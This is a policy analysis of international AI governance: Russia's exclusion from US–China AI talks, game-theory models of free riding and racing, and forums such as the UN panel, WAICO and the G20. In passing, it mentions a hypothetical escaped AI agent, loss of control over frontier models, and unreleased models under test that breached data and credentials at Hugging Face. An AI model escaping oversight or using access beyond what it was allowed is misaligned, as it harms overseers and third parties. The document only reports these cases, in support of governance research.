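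- On November 18 he said that American companies wanted to invest in joint Russian–Chinese projects, particularly in energy (Zakharova, 2026, *Дмитриев указал на интерес США в инвестировании совместных проектов РФ и КНР*).

Some American companies are plausibly interested, because data centres need a lot of electricity and Russia has cheap energy. But Dmitriev's job is to attract investors, and interested companies may not sign contracts. A joint data centre would also need advanced chips, which American export controls keep out of Russia. Even if one opened, it would be a commercial project and would not make Russia party to any safety rule, although the American government could make safety terms a condition of supplying the chips.

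### How exclusion could change Russian behaviour

Russia's most immediate loss from being outside the dialogue is information. If an American agent escaped, as in the earlier example, Russian officials would have to judge from technical traces whether it was an accident or an American attack, during a war in which they expect attacks. The United States and China would lose information too, because Russia would have no agreed way to warn them about an accident of its own.

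Russia would not need a seat in the SI Dialogue to fix this. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to send a warning about interference in the American election. The two governments could extend that arrangement to AI accidents without asking China. After years of war and broken contacts, though, it is hard to know how quickly either side would answer a message or how far it would believe it.

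Exclusion also lowers Russia's standing. For half a century Moscow signed agreements with Washington on the most dangerous technology of the day, and in AI Beijing has taken that place. The Shenzhen meeting made up for some of this. According to a CNN article that InoSMI published in Russian translation as *Россия и Китай получили козырь против США* (2026), the meeting itself mattered more to the three leaders than any agreements, and it gave Moscow a chance to strengthen its international position. If recognition is much of what the Kremlin wants, the other two governments could offer it without giving up much, for instance by briefing Russia after each round of talks. But if recognition is all it wants, Russia may be satisfied with attending such meetings and not sign any agreement.

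A state outside an agreement also has less reason to help it succeed. Russia could oppose American proposals at the UN, or offer its services to countries that dislike the terms set by the US and China. It could also veto any AI penalty that needed the Security Council's approval. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, even though it had voted for those sanctions.

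That example also weakens the case for including Russia, because Russia helped make those rules and later obstructed them. With a seat, Russia could block decisions and learn things about American and Chinese models that neither government wants it to know. There is little sign so far that the SI Dialogue has changed Russian conduct, since Russia was calling for UN leadership and complaining about sanctions well before September 2026.

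Dependence on China may be the most lasting effect. Since Western suppliers left, Russian developers have had few alternatives to Chinese hardware and Chinese open-weight models. If Moscow also has to learn from Beijing what the United States and China have agreed, it will depend on China for information as well. Putin's fear that a foreign supplier could shut off technology Russia relies on applies to Chinese suppliers too, although his examples were companies that had left Russia. This dependence gives Russia a reason to keep funding its own models, even where they are worse, and to want some direct contact with Washington.

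### Could China answer for Russia?

China could carry messages to Russia but could not accept obligations on Russia's behalf without Russian consent. In a joint statement in May 2024, the two governments agreed to consult regularly on AI and to coordinate their positions on AI regulation in international bodies, and Russia welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Russia also backs WAICO, the organisation China is promoting from Shanghai. Both governments want the UN at the centre of AI governance.

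China and Russia hold similar positions, but that does not mean China represents Russia in the dialogue. When Guo answered in September, Guo did not suggest that China speaks for anyone else there. China would have reasons to avoid that role, since it would share the blame if Russia then broke a rule. Moscow would probably dislike the arrangement too, because it wants other states to treat it as a great power in its own right.

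Whether China could press Russia to comply is harder to judge. China has the means, because Russia needs Chinese goods and buyers much more than China needs Russian ones. Many Chinese banks did delay or refuse payments from Russian customers after Washington threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, but that pressure came from the United States, and the banks were protecting themselves.

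Beijing has had poor results when it has relied on words alone. On March 21, 2023, Xi and Putin signed a statement saying that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that Russia would place some in Belarus, and China did not visibly punish Russia for it.

China and Russia also tend not to press each other on arms control. In 2020, when the Trump administration wanted China to join nuclear talks with Russia, Moscow declined to push Beijing and said the decision was China's. Beijing could easily give Washington the same answer about Russia and AI. It might act differently if a Russian accident or a Russian-based criminal group threatened Chinese networks, because China would then be defending itself. A promise to withhold chips or computing services from a state that broke agreed safety rules would be stronger evidence that China was willing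 to use its leverage, but Beijing has made no such promise in public.

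## Why is agreement among all states hard to reach?

Agreement among all states is hard mainly because a state can often benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself, which economists call free riding. An agreement lasts only if each party is better off inside it than outside. How much free riding matters depends on the risk, because some AI risks call for restraint from nearly every state and others only from the few that can build the most capable systems.

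### Ten equal states

The economist Scott Barrett modeled how many states will join and stay in an agreement that no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. A simpler version of the model, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), needs only two numbers: how much a state loses by restraining itself, and how much its restraint benefits each state.

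Suppose each of ten equal states could restrain its AI developers. A state that did so would lose 10 units of whatever it values, but every state, itself included, would gain 4 units from the added safety. No state would act alone, because it would lose 10 units and gain only 4. If all ten acted, each would gain 40 units and lose 10, for a net gain of 30.

| States that restrain | Net gain for each of them | Gain for each other state | Total gain |
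|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 120 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 270 |
| 10 | 30 | none left | 300 |

An agreement among three states is stable. If one of them left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside and would get only 6 inside. Economists call these conditions internal and external stability. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this literature, attributes the "grim result" to free riding. In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here 10 divided by 4 is 2.5, so three states join and the world gets 90 of a possible 300.

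A participation threshold, a rule that the agreement takes effect only once a certain number of states have joined, can bring in all ten states only if they believe the others will keep to it. If the threshold is ten and one state refuses to join, the other nine get nothing by keeping to the rule but 26 each by going ahead anyway. The last state can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe the threat. A threshold of three would be believable, because two states would do better to give up than to go ahead. Similarly, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to ratify it.

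In Barrett's model, an agreement among all states holds only when it achieves little. If restraint by one state took 10 units from that state and gave every state 1.1, all ten states would join and stay, because the other nine would lose by restraining themselves without the tenth. Each would gain only 1 unit, though. If restraint gave every state 4 units instead, the possible gain would be thirty times as large, but only three states would join. The three-state agreement would still produce a larger total gain (90 units against 10), so the number of signatures is a poor measure of an agreement's worth.

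### Whose restraint matters?

The ten-state example assumes that safety depends on total effort. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) also covers benefits that depend on the least careful state and benefits that a single state can supply. Different AI risks fit different cases.

AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks come closest to the example. Each state that pursues its criminals and makes developers maintain safeguards slightly reduces attacks on everyone. No single state's effort is decisive, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. One state's restraint can also push the activity elsewhere, which economists call leakage. For example, a company might move its work to a country with looser rules.

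Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus is different, because one permissive state exposes all the others. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this category. Suppose that each state still gives up 10 by restraining itself, but receives 40 if all ten do so and nothing if even one does not. A state that left the full agreement would lose its net gain of 30, so no state benefits from free riding and all ten could remain. But each state now has to trust every other, because its own restraint is wasted if any of them fails.

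One reluctant state would then have great bargaining power. Suppose Russia valued the added safety at 5 instead of 40. It would lose 5 by joining, so the other nine would have to offer it at least that much. Since they stand to gain 270 between them, Russia could ask for far more. Other states might be willing to take part but unable to. Smallpox eradication also depended on every country, and the poorest needed help to eliminate the disease. Barrett estimates that eradication repaid its cost about 459 times over, yet voluntary contributions from other countries were "miserly".

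Loss of control over a frontier model might depend only on the few states able to train one. If only two of the ten states could build such a system, restraint by the other eight would add nothing. Suppose that when either of the two shows restraint, it loses 10 and every state, itself included, gains 6. If both do so, each gains 2 overall. If one gave up restraint, the other would lose 4 by continuing and would have reason to give it up too, so both have a reason to stay. The other eight each gain 12 without doing anything, but this does no harm because their restraint isn't needed.

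The number of states whose cooperation is needed can grow, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as algorithms become more efficient, dangerous capabilities need less computing power, so controls on hardware only delay their spread. Two states might contain a danger when it first appears, but once the capability has spread, their safety could depend on the least careful state that has it.

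Some contributions to safety do not require an agreement. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, which countries around the world now use. Similarly, one country could develop a better method of testing models or keeping them under control and give it to everyone. Free riding is harmless here as long as somebody benefits enough to pay for the work and is willing to share it.

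### When states are racing

In Barrett's example the cost of restraint is fixed. In a race it depends on what rivals do, because a state that slows down may see another overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with teams that could stand for companies or national projects. The model works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It also chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
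- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

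Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times *e*, because the rival's system would have worked with probability *s*, and its success would have left the team worse off by *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely for no benefit. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

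When μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two, because two teams then take every precaution. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each learns its own capability, and stays at 67% when each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. More teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal,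 because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The percentages come from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The teams also choose their safety levels only once and cannot bargain or react to one another, which leaves out most of diplomacy. Even so, the role of enmity seems realistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Bessent's remark in June that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead is consistent with that warning.

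More recent work mostly supports the finding about the number of competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to do this, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the figures themselves. Each company races harder as more join, if the extra companies do not add danger. If they do, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

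Racing is not inevitable, though, even when nobody can enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, talks could help by changing expectations, even without producing an enforceable limit.

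Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The findings differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. A rival that can hide its progress for some time can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, so breaking the truce becomes more attractive. This suggests that governments would benefit more from exchanging proof of restraint than news of how far ahead each side is.

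### Many members or strict rules

Governments can attract more members to a treaty by asking less of them. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. In the ten-state example, suppose that a state taking a minor precaution loses 3, while every state, including that one, gains 4. Each state would take the precaution without a treaty, so a treaty requiring it would change nothing even if all ten states joined and complied.

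This is partly why the AI declarations so far are broad. Fifty-five states could endorse the American declaration on military AI because it did not require them to give up any weapon or allow inspections.

A treaty that includes every state can still suffer from free riding. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) points out that when a treaty is negotiated by consensus, every party free rides by doing too little. Stricter terms would give states more reason to leave, and the others could not credibly punish them for leaving. Barrett describes a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one, and argues that the broad treaty can do better when sharing the work among more states lowers the total cost.

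By that reasoning, incident reporting suits a broad agreement, because each new member adds warnings and puts little burden on the others. A limit on training frontier models is better suited to a narrow agreement, because it is very demanding and most states have no frontier training to limit.

Consensus rules can make a broad agreement even shallower, because under them a conference adopts a text only if no state formally objects. In August 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document of a review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 member states, because of passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. At a conference on AI, the same rule would let Russia, or a much smaller state, block a text for reasons unrelated to AI. Negotiators who expect an objection tend to weaken the text in advance.

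Voting prevents one state from blocking a text, and Russia itself used a vote to start work on the cybercrime convention over American opposition. But a state that loses the vote can still refuse to join the treaty. Voting therefore solves the problem if the treaty can work without that state, but only delays the refusal until ratification if safety depends on the least careful state.

### Unequal states and private companies

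Real states differ from one another far more than Barrett's ten do, and this can make agreement easier. A state that benefits enough may pay for the whole effort, or pay others to join. Negotiators can also leave out states that hardly affect the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating on climate with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and for frontier training the list would be much shorter. Russia lacks the chips to train a frontier model, so it gives up little by promising not to train one, and other states gain little from that promise. They would gain much more from a Russian promise to stop criminals from misusing published models.

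Rich countries can pay poorer ones to join, but each rich country would prefer that another one paid. Barrett observed this problem in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where the hard part became getting rich countries to provide the money.

Inequality between states can also make restraint harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which calculates when self-interest would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence, notes that the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners. But a close contest is not necessarily safer. In an illustrative case from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from advancing secretly would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

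Most of these models also treat a state as a single player, although in the United States private companies build the frontier AI systems. A government that signs an agreement still has to control its companies, which may gain from moving fast even when the country does not. Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the total risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all.

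There is reason to doubt that voluntary pledges will slow the AI race. Five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, accepting safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The audits could make development safer, but according to Gan, each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

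Companies may still want a common rule, because none of them would lose its place under one. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development, and that other leaders of American AI firms, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players but acknowledges that the real race may also include private actors and smaller states. A US–China bargain that makes sense in a two-player model might therefore fail because of a company in a third country.

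### Secrecy and repeated dealings

Barrett argues that if an agreement gives states enough reason to stay, it will also deter cheating. The worst a cheat can do is behave like a state that has left, so the same punishment deters both. But this works only if other parties can detect cheating, and training runs are easier to hide than a withdrawal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a country could sign a safety agreement and continue development through a classified programme or a private company. For AI, cheating is therefore a separate problem from free riding, and a state might prefer signing and cheating to staying openly outside.

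A state's temptation to break an agreement depends partly on what the agreement covers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging a proposed agreement by how much breaking it first would improve a state's chance of winning the AI race. By that measure, a pause close to superintelligence is much more fragile than a promise to share test methods, which is fairly safe because breaking it brings almost no lead.

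States also deal with one another repeatedly, and many scholars have seen this as a solution. A state that breaks its word can expect others to retaliate later. In theory, if states care enough about the future, this threat can sustain cooperation among any number of them. Barrett objects that states can renegotiate. Suppose one of the ten states breaks the agreement, then offers to make amends by restraining itself for one round while the other nine do not. Each of the nine would get 4 that round instead of 30, so they would rather forgive the offender at once. If only three states had an agreement, the two enforcing it would each get 4 instead of 2, so they would willingly carry out the punishment.

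In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation this way, but three sometimes cannot. This is a good argument for the US–China format. Larger agreements could still survive if a collapse would bring a long and damaging delay before states could negotiate another.

Repeated dealings also require enough time to respond to cheating. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a state that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to gain a lead. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries can sustain a voluntary pause for about 19 months. The pause can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot hold even at the start if monitoring costs twice as much. These durations depend on assumed costs, but the comparison shows how much cheap monitoring could matter.

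### Disagreement about the danger

Unlike the states in Barrett's example, real governments disagree about the value of restraint. Trump opposes global rules that might constrain AI, and Putin has warned against excessive bans. A government that considers a catastrophe very unlikely will see little benefit in restraint, however well negotiators design the agreement, and may see no reason not to race even if another government that judges the risk to be higher is ready to hold back.

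An agreement can survive considerable disagreement when safety depends on total effort. In the ten-state example, three governments would still have a stable agreement even if the other seven dismissed the danger entirely. But if safety depends on the least careful state, a single government that does not believe in the danger is enough to defeat the others' efforts, and they would have to persuade, pay or pressure it.

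A government may also exaggerate its doubts to win more concessions for joining. Shared tests of what a model can do would help with sincere doubts, but they would not sway a government that already believes in the danger and is holding out for a better offer.

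## What have worldwide forums achieved?

Forums that include more than the United States and China have produced shared evidence, common principles and regular meetings, but no binding limit on the most capable models. Russia was absent from the first AI summit in 2023. Since then it has joined a Chinese-led AI organisation and endorsed principles promoted by the United States.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

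Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration has no legal force, and its main effects came from what governments set up alongside it. Britain and the United States announced the institutes now called UK AISI and CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

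At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU endorsed a ministerial statement on AI safety. China attended but did not endorse it. Sixteen companies, none of them Russian, went further than the governments. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of them was the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Publishing that model did not necessarily break the promise, because each company sets its own threshold and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed it.

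About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted the statement to include more on global governance and national security. A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and reportedly Russia, endorsed a voluntary declaration, mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits.

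The number of endorsements tripled while the summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The hosts changed the subject deliberately, because France wanted to discuss investment and India development. Barrett's trade-off between narrow but deep and broad but shallow treaties may therefore not fully explain the shift, especially since the smaller Bletchley summit had imposed no obligations either.

### A binding convention

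The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It binds only those that ratify, so the American signature alone commits the United States to very little.

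The convention also leaves out much of what a safety regime would need to cover. It sets no limit on training frontier models and excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each government may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

Russia could not easily have joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the Council expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values, so both governments are unlikely to join.

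### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond. Neither body can make binding rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

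The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also put the United States at about 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's figures, which cover all AI computing power, are somewhat lower for both countries. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

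The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work. This is a sensible way to keep rival governments reading the same report. But it leaves the task of turning the findings into policy to the Dialogue, which has a weaker mandate. The panel has three years, whereas the Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

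All 193 UN members had a seat at the first session, held on July 6 and 7 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments gave top priority to capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves), while most other groups put safety first. A worldwide body that follows its members' wishes may therefore spend more effort on spreading AI than on restraining it.

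### WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization goes further than the UN bodies in one respect, because states join it by treaty. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), 12 of the signatories were Asian and 10 were African, and the rest included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia.

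Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On November 6, China became the first to ratify, by a decision of its legislature's standing committee. Xinhua reported 38 founding members by November 9.

Russia followed quickly, and Vesti reported on November 18 that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed an order accepting the agreement. Two sources agree that Russia signed the agreement in July but differ on who signed for it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) names Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству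 в сфере ИИ* (2026) names the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev.

WAICO's announced functions are modest. The RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, lists three in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI, but none of the listed functions gives it the power to inspect a laboratory, stop a release or punish a member.

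The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not part of the UN. Although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, the General Assembly does not control WAICO, and UN members do not have to join it. China can present the two as complementary, but a separate organisation in Shanghai is somewhat at odds with Beijing's position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

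China's case for WAICO is that poorer countries need help to share in the benefits of AI. In November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Many of these countries cannot afford to train large models, so free models and technical training would be useful. Their governments' priorities at the UN suggest that they want this help.

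Others see WAICO as a bid for influence. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes it as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI. Its functions could help Chinese companies, which publish the best open-weight models. A country that trains its engineers on those models and adopts matching standards will find it harder to switch to American ones later. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

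Both readings can be true, since a country can receive useful help and become more dependent on whoever provides it. A third view is that WAICO has not done enough to justify either. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said it was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it had no Western and few African members. The remark about Africa is a little harsh, because African countries made up a third of the original signatories, though that is fewer than a fifth of the continent's states.

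Whether WAICO becomes an open body will probably depend on its voting rules, budget and choice of staff. If members can adopt a standard that Chinese companies dislike, it will look much more open. If China pays for most of the work and appoints the staff, the formal equality of members will matter less.

States have so far been able to join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and in July it became a founding member of WAICO. The draft American letter of August would make it harder to belong to both.

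### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

The G20, a group of most of the world's largest economies, has a useful record of getting Russia, China and the United States to accept the same wording. In 2019 its ministers took up AI for the first time. The Japan Times (2019) noted that neither China nor Russia had signed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The G20 then adopted principles drawn from the OECD's, and both governments accepted them. They evidently found the principles easier to accept in a forum where they were members.

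The G20 has not always reached full consensus. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) reports that it and Argentina declined to endorse the leaders' declaration. South Africa, the host, announced that the others had reached "sufficient consensus", although the G20's practice had been to require that no member object. The declaration called for AI that serves people and supports development.

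The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and drafted a very different text. Ministers adopted the Carolina Principles at a meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 2. The voluntary principles ask governments to fund basic research, rely on existing rules for each industry where they can, and let companies test new products under supervision. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that adopting them would not mean harmonising laws or regulators, according to *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026).

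*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains no ban on new AI regulators and never mentions AI by name. Press accounts made the Principles sound stricter. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), for example, reports that they call on governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI. Under the Principles, new regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Loss of control over an AI system would seem to qualify, so a government could endorse the Principles and still regulate frontier models. However, the Principles tend to favour speed, since they call on governments to consider the drawbacks of delay.

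Russia endorsed the Principles, though the text says that ministers "support" it and carries no list of signatories. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "all 20 countries agree" (IANS, 2026). Statements by the Russian minister Shadaev are better evidence. *Шадаев назвал успешной встречу G20 по инновациям в США* (Shafirko, 2026) reports that he called the results of the meeting consensus documents and said they contained several Russian positions. A minister would be unlikely to claim credit for a text that his government had rejected.

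Shadaev mentioned respect for national sovereignty, a risk-based approach to innovation, and overcoming barriers to technology transfer, which are three of those positions. The Principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. On technology transfer, they offer only "voluntary technology partnerships", which give Russia no claim to American chips. G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the Principles at their summit in Florida this month.

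### How the three governments acted

The table leaves out texts on military AI. The entries for New Delhi and for the vote on the UN panel are based on press reports.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
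| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| UN Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Sought an amendment and failed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Declined | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution 79/325, 2025 | No vote taken | No vote taken | No vote taken |
| G20 Johannesburg declaration, 2025 | Absent, declined | Joined | Joined |
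| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Members of the UN panel, 2026 | Voted against | Voted for | Voted for |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Not a signatory | Signed, ratified | Signed, accepted |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

All three governments have explicitly endorsed the same text only three times, once in 2019, once in New Delhi and once in Chapel Hill. Each text was voluntary and required little change in their behavior, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow agreement.

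Russia wants the UN to write the rules for AI but also wants protection from them. The Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital technology, called for the panel and the Dialogue. It was part of a larger pact, to which Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. Russia, like the United States, would probably resist a strong UN inspectorate.

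The United States endorsed or signed nearly every text it was offered under Biden, but under Trump it has refused those it did not shape, with the New Delhi text as the main exception. A regime that depends on American support has to survive changes of president, and none of these voluntary texts was designed to do so.

### What a large forum can do

A worldwide scientific panel can give governments a common starting point. An official in Nairobi or Moscow may distrust a warning from an American company but take it more seriously from experts the UN chose from every region. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that the main international reports were converging on a similar list of risks, including biosecurity and effects on jobs and personal autonomy. Agreement on that list makes it harder for a government to dismiss a danger as a rival's invention,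 though it will not settle what governments should do.

Large forums also give small states a part in decisions that affect them. El Salvador and Estonia cannot train frontier models, but their diplomats ran the UN Dialogue. Taking part could make states more likely to comply later, because those that help to write a rule have less reason to reject it as something Washington and Beijing imposed. It does not guarantee compliance, however, as Russia's record on the North Korea sanctions shows.

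Some of the most practical benefits of worldwide forums are incidental, such as meetings on the sidelines. Domino Theory reports that Kratsios met the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, this way at Chapel Hill, shortly before the formal US–China talks. A large organisation can also do preparatory work that a bilateral channel needs. The OECD has a taxonomy of AI incidents, while the US–China incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, but they could still use its categories.

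These forums lack access to the places where companies build the models. The UN panel cannot demand an unreleased model or a laboratory's accident records. Participants in the same discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk beyond what the companies publish. One pointed to a recent case in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. National bodies have more access. CAISI, for example, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A UN panel could not easily obtain such agreements while Washington opposes UN control of AI.

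Broad forums have not produced binding limits on frontier AI development. The summits and the G20 issue voluntary texts, the UN bodies can only advise and discuss, and the Council of Europe's treaty contains no such limits. For now, a worldwide forum could more plausibly define terms, collect warnings and train officials than stop a dangerous training run.

### The American objection to UN leadership

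The Trump administration objects to UN-led governance on principle. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Before the vote on the panel's members in February, an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. At the Dialogue in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW.

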